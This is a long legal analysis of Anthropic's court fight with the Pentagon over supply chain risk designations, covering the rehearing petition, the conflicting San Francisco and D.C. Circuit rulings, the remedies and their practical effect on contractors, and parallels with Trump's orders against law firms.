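On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) described four arguments in the filing. Anthropic argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without requiring evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the required notice based on "a single conclusory sentence" about urgency, and that the majority should not have treated the omission as harmless.

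In its due process argument, Anthropic said that it had received less protection than "purported foreign terrorist organizations." This was probably a reference to *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), in which the D.C. Circuit required the State Department to give a group notice before putting it on the terrorism list, unless the government could show a particular need to delay notice.

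On speech, Anthropic objected that the majority had found no retaliatory intent despite the Department's own words. It cited Hegseth's remarks about "sanctimonious rhetoric," "defective altruism" and "ideology," and Lin's finding of "direct evidence" that speech had motivated the parallel designation. The criticism is reasonable and addresses the majority's weakest step, but it may not be Anthropic's strongest argument for rehearing. Under the federal appellate rules, a full court rehears a case when the panel has departed from precedent or the question is exceptionally important. A disagreement about what one angry post proves mostly affects one case. Disagreement with a trial judge in California does not count as a conflict under those rules, although it may help show that the case is important.

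The meaning of "manipulate" affects every company that sells technology to the government, and Anthropic seems to have recognized this. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it warned that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. That risk would be just as serious for a company that had never spoken publicly. The full court could adopt Henderson's reading and strike down the designation without deciding anything about speech.

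The Department told CNBC that it does not comment on pending litigation. Its silence means little, because the rules bar the winning side from answering a rehearing petition unless the court asks. The court had not ruled on the petition by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. This is some evidence that the court is willing to correct panels that side with the executive. But rehearings are rare, and three reversals don't show how often the court lets such rulings stand.

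### Whether the two courts conflict

The two courts ruled a month apart on Anthropic's claims about the same week in February and reached opposite results. Several differences between the cases might explain why.

| | San Francisco court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, which concerns "an adversary" | Section 4713, which concerns "any person" |
| Measures | Presidential Directive, Hegseth Directive and Section 3252 designation | Section 4713 designation |
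| Record | Sworn statements, the government's answers at two hearings, and later talks about Mythos | The Department's file, Anthropic's response to it, and the June 3 decision |
| Procedure | Summary judgment, with the government having to prove the same-decision defense | Petition for review, with Anthropic having to prove causation |
| Protected speech | Public criticism of the Department's position in the negotiations | Advocacy about the safe use and regulation of AI |
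| Cause | The criticism was a substantial motive | The refusal of the contract term |

The two courts' readings of the statutes conflict little, because an American software company can be a person under the broader statute without being an adversary under Section 3252. Bot Mutiny reported that Katsas wrote he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, but that they did not control a review Congress had assigned to his court alone. His remark does not settle the disagreement about motive. The First Amendment forbids retaliation under either statute, so Lin's finding that officials wanted to punish criticism is not limited to Section 3252.

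The difference in the measures under review explains more. Lin had to account for a ban covering every agency and a boycott that the government's own lawyer could not justify, and a wish to keep Claude off military networks explains neither. Katsas reviewed one department's decision about its own supply chain, which is much closer to what a dissatisfied customer might do anyway. A judge could consistently find that speech caused the ban and the boycott but not the department's designation.

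The two designations are harder to separate. Hegseth made both determinations on March 3, and the Department delivered the two letters together. It is difficult to believe that he signed one because of Amodei's statements and the other only because of the contract. The government could argue that he had stronger grounds under the broader statute and would have signed that one regardless of the statements. Katsas instead found that speech played no part, which conflicts with Lin's finding.

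The two courts had different records. Lin also had the government lawyer's admissions about the boycott, Michael's friendly email of March 4 and the evidence about Mythos. Some of this may have reached the D.C. Circuit through the briefs, but Katsas had less reason to dwell on it because he was not reviewing the boycott. Both courts had the documents that bear most directly on motive, Hegseth's post and Michael's memorandum. The different records can explain why Lin was more confident in her conclusion, but probably not why Katsas saw no causal connection.

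Judges reviewing an agency's decision usually accept its factual conclusions if the record reasonably supports them, and Katsas did so when he found "ample support" for the security risk. But Hegseth had made no finding about whether he was retaliating, so the judges had no conclusion to defer to on that question. Katsas and Rao had to determine his motive from the documents alone, and Anthropic had the burden of proof.

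Lin granted summary judgment, which requires that no reasonable factfinder could decide for the other side. A month later, two appeals judges decided for the government on much of the same evidence. Their decision gives the government a respectable argument that Lin should have held a trial, though it does not prove that she was wrong about Hegseth. The argument is weaker for the ban and the boycott, which Katsas never considered.

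Lin and Katsas defined Anthropic's speech differently, and this difference probably mattered most. In March, Lin wrote that the evidence suggested the government was punishing Anthropic "for criticizing the government's contracting position in the press." The passage appears in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, a copy of her order on the forum LessWrong. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* described her August decision in nearly the same terms. Katsas instead asked whether the Department had punished Anthropic for advocating AI safety.

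Katsas and Lin could both be right about the speech they described. The Department may have been indifferent to Anthropic's support for AI regulation but furious that Amodei took a private negotiation to the newspapers. Officials' tolerance of years of essays and lobbying is good evidence on whether they retaliated against Anthropic for its policy views, which was Katsas's question, but weak evidence on whether they retaliated because it made the dispute public, which was Lin's.

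To reject the claim as Lin defined it, Katsas would have needed to find that Hegseth would have designated Anthropic even if Amodei had refused in a private letter. Hegseth's threat of February 24 supports that finding, and Michael's complaint about the press counts against it. Katsas built his timeline around the threat and, in the passages Reason reprinted, did not mention the complaint. Lin's March analysis focused on the complaint and did not mention the threat.

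## What the two judgments changed in practice

Lin and Katsas disagreed about Hegseth's motive, but the government can obey both rulings because they concern different measures. Lin blocked the Presidential Directive, the Hegseth Directive and the Section 3252 designation, while Katsas left the Section 4713 designation in force. As a result, Anthropic may sell Claude to the rest of the government, and to defense contractors for their other business, but the Department can keep Claude out of military work.

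### The March injunction

Lin's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), a three-page document separate from her opinion, barred the defendant agencies from carrying out the Presidential Directive, enforcing anything they had already done in response to it, or issuing guidance to help others comply with it. It also barred the Department and Hegseth from enforcing the Section 3252 designation or the Hegseth Directive, including the secondary boycott.

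Anthropic had not sued Trump himself, and Lin gave him no orders. She did not need to, because a presidential ban on using Claude has little effect unless agencies carry it out. She told the government to report by April 6 on how it was complying. She also set a token bond of $100, which Anthropic had to post to compensate the government if the injunction turned out to be wrong.

Lin also wrote that the Department could still take any lawful action that was open to it on February 27, before the two posts. It did not have to use Claude, and it could switch to other AI providers if it followed the applicable regulations, statutes and constitutional rules. She was restoring Anthropic's position only as a possible supplier.

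The order took effect on April 2. The next day, the General Services Administration announced it was restoring Anthropic's technology "to the status quo," according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*, a law firm's summary for contractors. The agency put Claude back on its main purchasing schedule and in its own chat service.

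In July Mongan told Lin that most agencies had kept working with Anthropic, that two had paused contracts, and that he knew of none that had canceled one since the injunction. But Harlow said that several agencies were only running pilot programs that would expire around the end of August, and that many used Claude through another vendor, Parloff reported. An agency may let a pilot expire for ordinary reasons, so Anthropic would have trouble proving that Trump's post was the real reason.

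### The dispute over a second attempt

At the July 30 hearing, the lawyers also argued about what should happen to the Section 3252 designation if Anthropic won. A judge who finds an agency's decision unlawful normally vacates it, which cancels its legal effect, and remands the matter, which sends it back to the agency to reconsider. Sometimes a judge remands without vacatur, which leaves the flawed decision in force while the agency repairs it. Anthropic would then have remained a designated supply chain risk during the repairs.

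Lin asked Mongan whether the Department should get a chance to make a lawful designation. Mongan said he saw no practical way for it to make one, but he did not object to a remand as a formality. According to Parloff, Harlow called the case a "prime candidate for remand without vacatur" because the Department would probably correct any procedural oversights and reach the same decision. Mongan replied that this remedy was not meant for errors as serious as these.

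When deciding whether to vacate an agency's action, the Ninth Circuit weighs the seriousness of the agency's errors against the disruption that vacatur would cause. In *California Communities Against Toxics v. EPA* (2012), it left a flawed environmental approval in place because stopping work on a new power plant might have led to blackouts. The government faced no comparable disruption in Anthropic's case, because it had already operated under the preliminary injunction for almost four months and the Department could still exclude Anthropic under Section 4713.

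Harlow's proposal made the most sense for the procedural errors. If Hegseth's only error had been failing to discuss less intrusive measures, his staff could have written the missing analysis. But a better memorandum could not cure retaliation. Hegseth would have had to decide again for a different reason, and his lawyer had just predicted that he would reach the same result.

The lawyers nearly agreed about the secondary boycott. Mongan saw no reason for a remand, since the government had admitted that Hegseth had no authority to impose the boycott. Harlow said a remand would not matter if Lin vacated the February 27 post, but suggested that she could remand without vacatur if she wanted Hegseth to clarify whether the boycott existed. That would have left contractors waiting for Hegseth to explain an order that the government had called legally meaningless in March.

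### The August judgment

On August 27 Lin vacated the Section 3252 designation and remanded it, so the designation no longer applied but the Department could try again. She also vacated the secondary boycott and the steps other agencies had taken to carry out the Presidential Directive. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, she declared that the challenged actions violated the First Amendment, the Due Process Clause and the Administrative Procedure Act, and prohibited the government from giving effect to the directives.

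That prohibition is a permanent injunction. Unlike the March order, it does not end with the case, although a higher court can still overturn it. While vacatur cancels a decision, an injunction commands officials, and a judge can hold them in contempt if they disobey. The injunction matters most for the Presidential Directive. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act, so Lin could not use that law to vacate Trump's order. She could vacate what the agencies had done because of the order and forbid them to do more.

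MeriTalk listed eight agencies, besides the Department, whose final orders to stop using Anthropic's products Lin found unlawful:

- the Treasury, State, Energy and Homeland Security departments
- the Federal Housing Finance Agency
- the General Services Administration
- the Office of Personnel Management
- the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Anthropic lost the same claim against the departments of Health and Human Services, Commerce, and Veterans Affairs, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and NASA. Courts can generally review only final agency actions under the Administrative Procedure Act, and Anthropic had not shown that any of these five agencies had taken final action. The loss probably made little difference to the company, since there was no final order for Lin to cancel.

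Anthropic also did not win its claim that Trump had exceeded his powers. According to the Clearinghouse, the company sought summary judgment only on its other claims. It got much the same protection without winning this one, but Lin did not rule that a president lacks the authority to ban a supplier across the government for a lawful reason.

The government asked the judge to delay the judgment for seven days. She refused because the government had operated under the preliminary injunction for more than five months and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm.

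As in March, the Department could still choose another vendor by lawful means. In theory, it could also make a new Section 3252 designation, but it would need new evidence, because Lin had found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage Claude. It also had little reason to try, since Hegseth had already excluded the company under the broader statute. Agencies sometimes give up after a remand. In 2019, the Trump administration dropped the citizenship question from the census within weeks of the Supreme Court sending it back to the Commerce Department.

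Anthropic will get no compensation for the deals it lost. The Administrative Procedure Act does not allow money damages, and in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Supreme Court refused to let people sue federal officers for damages over First Amendment retaliation. A company in Anthropic's position can get a court to stop an unlawful measure, but it cannot recover what it lost before the court intervened.

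### What the Section 4713 designation still forbids

The D.C. Circuit explained in September that Section 4713 allows the Department to refuse to contract with Anthropic and to bar subcontracts that use Anthropic to perform the Department's work. These powers cover nearly everything the Section 3252 designation did and, unlike the designation, are not limited to national security systems. Lin's judgment therefore made little difference to Anthropic's business with the Department.

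But the designation applies to only one department. The Treasury secretary, for example, would have to make a separate determination before using Section 4713 against Anthropic. The 2018 act also lets officials issue exclusion orders that cover many agencies, but Wiley Connect noted in April that the government had not issued one against the company.

Suppose a contractor maintains a logistics system for the Army, processes benefit claims for the Department of Veterans Affairs and sells accounting software to hospitals. It wants to use Claude for all three.

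| Use of Claude | Hegseth's February 27 post, read literally | After both judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic supplies Claude as a subcontractor on the Army system | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Programmers use Claude under an ordinary license to write code for the Army system | Forbidden | Unclear |
| Staff use Claude to process veterans' claims | Forbidden | Allowed, unless Veterans Affairs has its own lawful objection |
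| Staff use Claude to develop the hospital software | Forbidden | Allowed |

The programmers are the difficult case. The government had told Lin that the Section 3252 designation allowed this kind of licensed use. It added that the Department might still tell contractors not to do it, but would need some other authority to do so.

Those statements were about Section 3252. The same answer should probably apply under Section 4713, because it also covers subcontracts, but the government has not clearly committed to that answer. When the D.C. Circuit refused a stay in April, MeriTalk reported that the surviving label blocked contractors from using Anthropic's models on defense contracts, and it mentioned no exception for licensed tools. The Department's chief information officer had also extended the removal order to all defense contracts. A careful contractor would get the Army's written permission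 before letting its programmers use Claude.

Neither designation covers the contractor's other work, as the government told Lin and the D.C. Circuit noted in April. Veterans Affairs could still decide not to let Claude handle veterans' records, but it could not give Trump's post as the reason.

Even permitted uses can become impractical. MeriTalk reported in August that defense contractors had to remove all Anthropic software from "their networks" by September 29. That phrase probably means networks used for the Department's work, since a literal reading would include a network where the contractor develops its hospital software and would contradict what the government had told Lin. But a company that runs everything on one network might find it cheaper to drop Claude than to prove it keeps the Army project separate.

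After the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. If many do, the lawful designation will have some of the same effect as the boycott that Lin struck down. Her injunction binds the government but doesn't require contractors to keep using Anthropic's products.

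### The appeals and the removal of Claude

The government appealed the March injunction on April 2, despite talk that the two sides might revive their deal, as Axios' *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026) reported. The Ninth Circuit docketed the appeal as No. 26-2011. Later that month, the government asked the court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision, which might narrow the issues in the appeal, "if not obviate the need" for it, according to MLex's *US appeal of loss to Anthropic stayed by US Ninth Circuit* (2026). The court agreed and told the government to file a motion within 21 days after the D.C. Circuit case was resolved.

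If the September 25 decision resolved that case, the motion was due on October 16. But Anthropic had asked for a rehearing on October 13, so the government could reasonably say the case was still open. The Clearinghouse's October 19 update described the appeal as ongoing.

The appeal may never produce a ruling on retaliation. It concerns only the preliminary injunction, and appeals courts normally treat such an appeal as moot once the trial judge has entered a permanent injunction. To overturn the August judgment, the government would have to file a new appeal, ordinarily within 60 days, by October 26. The Clearinghouse's update recorded no such appeal, but the government still had a week left to file one.

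The Department meanwhile continued to remove Claude. In June, Michael said the Department was about two-thirds of the way through the transition, and at the July hearing Harlow gave September 30 as the completion date. The chief information officer's 180-day deadline passed at the beginning of September. On September 11, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Department was close to finishing the move on its classified systems.

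The Department seems to have finished removing Claude about when Harlow predicted. The BBC reported on October 5 that the Department had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products, according to the Korean news article *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). The Department had planned to finish by the end of August, but Claude was built into many of its systems, including Maven, a Palantir platform that analysts use to sort intelligence. The Department has turned to OpenAI, Google and xAI instead.

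If the full D.C. Circuit rehears the case and strikes down the Section 4713 designation, Anthropic could again compete for military contracts and subcontracts. But the Department would not have to reinstall Claude and could still insist on "all lawful uses" in any new agreement.

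## What the claim means for government leverage over AI companies

The Department removed Claude from its systems even though it lost in San Francisco, so winning a retaliation claim does not free a company from government pressure. How much the claim helps depends on the kind of pressure and on whose reasoning later judges follow. Lin's ruling does not bind other judges, but Katsas's opinion binds future D.C. Circuit panels unless the full court or the Supreme Court rejects his reasoning. Every challenge to a Section 4713 action has to go to the D.C. Circuit, so an official who wants to exclude an American supplier over a contract dispute now has an obvious reason to use Section 4713 instead of Section 3252.

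### Six kinds of pressure

The table applies to a company that, like Anthropic, has refused a contract term and publicly criticized the government. The right-hand column is more speculative because Katsas reviewed only one department's designation.

| Kind of pressure | If the San Francisco reasoning prevails | If the D.C. Circuit's reasoning prevails |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to buy, or ending a contract | Little restraint: an agency may choose another vendor, but may have to justify dropping an existing one over its criticism | Almost none, because the refused term explains the decision |
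| Insisting on contract terms | None, unless the term controls what the company says outside the contract | None |
| Security designations | The company wins if its criticism was a substantial motive and the government cannot show it would have acted anyway | The company loses if officials acted because it refused a term they considered essential |
| Orders to other agencies | The company wins if the orders punish its speech | Undecided, but a refused military term does not obviously explain a ban at the Treasury |
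| Pressure on customers | The company wins, even if the threat has no legal force | Undecided beyond subcontracts on the agency's own work, which Section 4713 lets officials forbid |
| Compelled supply | The claim helps only if the order is a reprisal for speech | Undecided, but a judge who sees the refusal as purely contractual would probably see no speech in it |

Most of the government's everyday leverage is in the first two rows of the table, where the courts barely disagree. Anthropic never asked a judge to strike down Hegseth's policy of putting "any lawful use" language in every AI contract. A company that sold mainly to the military might have to accept that language or close. Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers when it sued, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), so it could afford to lose the Department's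 business.

The protection in the fourth row may be weaker than it seems. Lin blocked a ban that Trump had announced without citing any law, but the 2018 supply chain act contains a lawful way to do something similar. TechNet's brief explains that Hegseth, the homeland security secretary and the director of national intelligence can each order agencies to stop buying a product or to remove it. They must first consult a federal council on supply chain security and give the company 30 days' notice. Together, their orders can cover nearly the whole executive branch. The act seems to use the same definition of supply chain risk for these orders as for Section 4713, so Katsas's broad reading would probably make them easier to issue. Challenges to these orders also go to the D.C. Circuit.

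Compelled supply is the least tested form of leverage. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept defense orders and fill them ahead of other work, and a willful refusal is a crime. But the Commerce Department's regulations allow a supplier to reject such an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment." Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The government would probably answer that the rule covers price and payment, not how the military uses the product. Neither argument depends on the First Amendment, but a speech claim would matter if Hegseth used the act to punish Amodei for an essay, or ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude.

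The San Francisco court's reasoning also restrains careful officials less than careless ones. Lin relied heavily on what Trump, Hegseth and Michael had written about the company. Calvert (2026), in *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, criticized the flimsy security allegations and the officials' habit of attacking businesses on social media, but officials can easily stop posting such attacks. If Michael had written only about opaque models and software updates, and Hegseth had issued the designation without comment, Anthropic would have had far less evidence of retaliatory motive. It could still have pointed to the timing and severity of the measures, but the timing was ambiguous.

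### The arguments over the rulings

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, supported Anthropic in both courts. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said in *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (2026) that the D.C. Circuit's decision "should alarm any government contractor." He objected that the court accepted that officials may not punish speech, yet dismissed their public denunciations of Anthropic.

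The larger worry for TechNet, CCIA and two other associations is about contracts. Since 1994, Congress has told agencies to buy ordinary commercial products where practicable, largely on the terms that private customers get. TechNet, writing for all four, argued that this system depends on companies being able to offer their usual terms without risking a security finding. It said companies would "rationally recalculate" whether government work was worth the risk if an agency could turn a disagreement over terms into such a finding.

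CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) traces much of this worry to two definitions. Katsas read "manipulate" to mean skillfully arrange, operate or control, and "deny" to mean decline to grant or allow. Those definitions cover many ordinary software practices. When a program stops working because its license has expired, for example, its maker is controlling its operation and declining to allow its use. Henderson wrote in her dissent that under this reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce its restrictions poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

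The fear that *any* refused term could lead to a designation is still exaggerated. Refusing to lower a price or deliver a month earlier does not manipulate how a product works, and Katsas had evidence of a dispute over a live operation. The secretary also has to make the statute's findings about necessity and less intrusive measures, though this requirement may not protect a company much in practice because the D.C. Circuit deferred to the Department on those findings. But a company whose terms limit what its software may do, as most AI developers' terms do, has good reason to worry.

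The EFF, a civil-liberties group, is more concerned about surveillance than about procurement, and argued that the government should not penalize a company for refusing to help conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Department spokesman Sean Parnell had said in February that the Department had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans," which he called illegal, according to the radio station WFMD. He also denied that the Department wanted to build autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

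If Parnell was right, the two sides disagreed less about what the military should do than about who should have the final say. But some of what worries the EFF may be legal. If surveillance laws haven't kept up with AI, as Anthropic argued, an agency could accept an "all lawful uses" term in good faith and still carry out surveillance that many Americans would object to.

A supplier's terms are a poor substitute for a surveillance law because the company can change them, an agency can choose another supplier, and Amodei is not an elected official. The better argument for protecting Anthropic is that its public refusal told people what the Department was asking for, so Congress and voters could decide whether to restrict it. They cannot make that decision if suppliers learn to keep such requests secret. This argument holds even if Anthropic's restrictions were foolish.

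The White House replied to the lawsuit by promising that American troops would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of any Big Tech leaders," Bloomberg Government reported. Thayer, who supports the government's position, made the same point more calmly. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but said it could not expect to become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations."

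This is a strong argument for refusing to depend on Anthropic, because a commander who relies on Claude cannot vote out its maker the way voters can replace a president who fights a war badly. It is less persuasive as a defense of what happened next, because the Department had adopted Claude with the restrictions in place and Amodei offered to help it change suppliers. Thayer's own principle that a company may criticize and decline would mean little if officials could respond by telling the company's other customers to leave.

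The Department could meet both Thayer's concern and the industry's fairly easily. It could decline to buy any model whose developer keeps control over lawful uses, and say so in advance, without making a finding about sabotage or manipulation. Competitors would then know that they would lose sales to the Department if they refused to give up that control. A contract clause could keep subcontractors from bringing the rejected model back in, though the Department would have to write it into many agreements and check that contractors followed it.

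### The law firms' cases

Trump had already used several of these kinds of pressure against law firms. In March 2025 he issued Executive Order 14230 against Perkins Coie, which had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. Similar orders followed against Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. The orders stripped the firms' lawyers of security clearances, barred them from government contracts and jobs, and excluded them from federal buildings, according to Morgan (2026), a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which filed a brief in the case. The Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders* adds that government contractors would have had to disclose whether they had hired the firms.

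Trump's requirement that government contractors disclose any business with Perkins Coie resembles the secondary boycott of Anthropic. A defense contractor that had to tell the Pentagon it used the firm might well hire other lawyers, even if the firm only handled its office leases. Trump was using contractors' fear of losing government work to take private business away from the firm.

All four firms sued and won. On May 2, 2025, Judge Beryl Howell struck down the Perkins Coie order in a 102-page opinion, condemning it as an attack on the independence of the legal profession, according to JURIST's *US judge rules Trump order against law firm Perkins Coie unconstitutional* (2025). Later that month, Judge Richard Leon permanently blocked the WilmerHale order. Reason (2025) reported that he found four First Amendment violations, two due process violations, and interference with the right to legal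 representation.

The Justice Department appealed, told the D.C. Circuit on March 2, 2026 that it would drop the appeals, and changed its mind a day later. The court let the appeals continue and heard argument on May 14. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* (2026) reported that the government's lawyer, Abhishek Kambli, focused on the president's control over security clearances. He argued that judges could not review a president's decision to revoke a clearance, even if the reason was someone's refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, according to Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al*. As of early December, the court did not appear to have ruled.

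WilmerHale now represents Anthropic and argued for it in both courts. Comparing the cases is useful, but the parallel is much closer for Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott than for the Section 4713 designation.

The largest difference is that the law firms had not refused to sign anything. Trump punished them over clients, causes and lawyers he disliked. The government had no failed negotiation to blame, so it could not have used Katsas's explanation for Anthropic's exclusion. A judge could easily decide whether Trump would have issued the orders if the firms had represented different people.

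Courts have also long protected the kind of work the law firms were doing. A lawyer who argues a client's case is speaking and petitioning a court, and the client has rights too. Anthropic's public statements have similar protection, but its refusal to license a product for certain uses may have none. The military also has an interest, as a customer, in how Claude behaves, while it had no comparable interest in who argued Clinton's cases.

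The law firms have the harder case on security clearances. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court gave the executive branch very broad discretion over who may see secrets, and Kambli relied on the same idea. The government could not make that argument in the same form against Anthropic, because Congress expressly told the D.C. Circuit to review Section 4713 actions, so it asked for deference instead.

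A victory for the firms would not overturn Katsas's decision, because one panel of the D.C. Circuit cannot overrule another. But if the judges wrote that officials may not use contractors to isolate a critic, or that a security explanation does not make an openly punitive order lawful, Anthropic could cite that ruling in any later dispute over a ban or a boycott.

### The terms other developers accepted

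Within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing, OpenAI reached an agreement that let the military use its models on a classified network. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said he was working with the Department to add more guardrails around surveillance, Bloomberg Government reported.

The first agreement may not show that the threats against Anthropic worked, because the speed of the deal suggests that OpenAI had probably been negotiating for some time. The threats had been public since mid-February and could have influenced the final terms, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want a contract that its main rival was about to lose.

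Altman's request for more guardrails is the more interesting evidence because he made it after Anthropic's treatment was widely known, and Hegseth did not designate OpenAI. The Department may object less to limits on surveillance than to a supplier that makes them a condition of sale. Altman had accepted a deal before asking for changes, and he had not accused the Department of demanding something he could not agree to in good conscience.

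OpenAI is an imperfect comparison for the retaliation claim because its terms and its tone both differed from Anthropic's, and either difference could explain its better treatment.

OpenAI's position also depends partly on the Department's goodwill. OpenAI said it relied on both technical and contractual safeguards. On Katsas's reading of Section 4713, a developer that builds a safeguard into a model is manipulating the model's design, whatever the motive. The Department presumably accepted OpenAI's safeguards when it signed the agreement, so a designation based on them would look strange. But if the two later disagreed about a surveillance guardrail, OpenAI would know that the Department had a broad power it could use.

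Google and xAI have probably accepted something close to the "any lawful use" language that Hegseth wanted in every AI contract by early July, but this is an inference from his policy, and their agreements could contain their own exceptions or technical safeguards.

### The evidence of chilled speech

Anthropic warned in its complaint about people "whose speech will be chilled." Some effects of the government's measures are well established, including canceled deals and nervous customers. TechNet reported that contractors spent weeks trying to work out what the social media posts meant and whether they had to rebuild their products. Companies could no longer separate the code they had written with Claude from the rest, so some could not tell how much of it they had.

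Confusion about the designation's scope made this worse. The Cato Institute's *Anthropic v. Department of War* described the designation as barring any federal contractor from working with Anthropic in any capacity, which is much broader than what the government told the courts. Cato had joined a brief in the case and still described the designation this way, so a cautious sales manager could easily have done the same.

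However, these are commercial costs. They show that a company may suffer for getting into Anthropic's position, which is a reason to expect companies to keep quiet but not evidence that any have.

In the most visible reaction from inside the industry, dozens of AI scientists and researchers at OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court in March, even though their employers wanted military contracts. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was among them. They backed both of the restrictions that had caused the dispute, writing that nobody can yet trust AI systems to select and kill targets without human control and opposing government use of the systems for mass surveillance of Americans. They also warned that the government's actions would harm American competitiveness in AI.

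But they signed in their personal capacities, and their employers did not join them. The D.C. Circuit listed fifteen outside briefs supporting Anthropic, from groups as different as Catholic theologians, former judges and retired military officers. None came from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Fear could explain their absence, but so could self-interest, because all three stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. Google also had a reason to help, as an investor in Anthropic, so its silence is slightly better evidence of fear than OpenAI's, though still weak.

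Anthropic kept speaking publicly, and its stand helped it commercially. Consumer demand for Claude in the days after the designation was "unprecedented," according to Bloomberg Government. A company with many private customers may calculate that a public fight with the Pentagon will bring in more business than it loses. A small defense start-up has no such commercial benefit to expect, and its decision not to write a critical essay would be almost impossible to detect.

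The law firms provide better evidence, because some of them yielded in public. Nine large firms made deals with the White House to avoid or remove similar orders, and each promised millions of dollars' worth of free legal work for causes Trump favored, according to Briefly's *Big Law thought it won its battle with Trump*. The legal commentator David Lat has reported that large firms are mostly absent from court challenges to Trump's policies. In July 2026, Mike Masnick of the blog Techdirt cited this as a sign that the orders had partly worked. In September, Law360's *Boutique Firms Emerge As Trump Admin's 'Achilles' Heel'* reported that small firms, less afraid of retribution, were taking an outsize share of such cases.

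The deals are direct evidence that the threat of an order changed what firms did, and firms made them before any court had finally ruled on whether such orders were lawful. The firms that sued won every case in the trial courts, but those that made deals had still promised the work. Fear may not explain every absence, because large firms have corporate clients who may dislike political cases under any president.

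AI companies could behave as the law firms did, though the comparison supports only a prediction. There are fewer of them, they are often larger, and the government needs their products, so they have more bargaining power than Paul Weiss had. But they also depend on the government for data center permits and export approvals as well as contracts, which gives officials more ways to make a dispute expensive.

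### Why quiet compliance produces no lawsuit

Suppose an AI developer has the same two restrictions as Anthropic. An official calls its chief executive, mentions what happened to Anthropic and asks the company to allow "all lawful uses." The developer removes the restrictions, cancels a planned article about surveillance and signs. The threat has worked better than it did against Anthropic, but a court has no designation to review and the developer has lost no contract.

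The developer would have trouble bringing a retaliation claim because the government never punished it for anything. It could instead allege that the official unlawfully coerced it, since a threat can violate the First Amendment even if nobody carries it out. That claim would be strongest for the canceled article. It would be weakest for the contract, because the Department is allowed to ask for the terms it wants. The developer would also need proof of the call, and it might be reluctant to sue a customer it had just decided not to offend.

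A company that stays silent because of Anthropic's experience, without being threatened itself, has an even weaker case. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), political activists challenged an Army program that collected information about civilians, saying that it discouraged them from speaking. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because a "subjective 'chill'" was not enough without a specific harm or the threat of one. A developer that canceled an article after reading about the designation would face the same objection.

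Members of the public are also unlikely to be able to sue on the developer's behalf. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), states and social media users said that federal officials had pressured platforms into removing posts. The Supreme Court held that they could not sue, largely because they had not shown that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused particular removals or would cause more. Americans worried about surveillance would have similar difficulty showing why a developer changed its usage policy, or that the change harmed them personally.

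The government can also end a case by offering a company relief. Paul Weiss, one of the nine firms that made deals, persuaded Trump to withdraw an order he had already issued, so no judge ruled on that order. Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Fight DOJ Bid to Revive Orders* (2026) reported that the firms that kept fighting cited the Paul Weiss deal when they asked the D.C. Circuit to uphold their victories. TechNet's brief cited an April CNBC report in which Trump said that Anthropic was shaping up and that a deal with the Department was possible. If Anthropic had accepted a deal that spring, both suits would probably have ended before either court reached a final decision on its speech claim.
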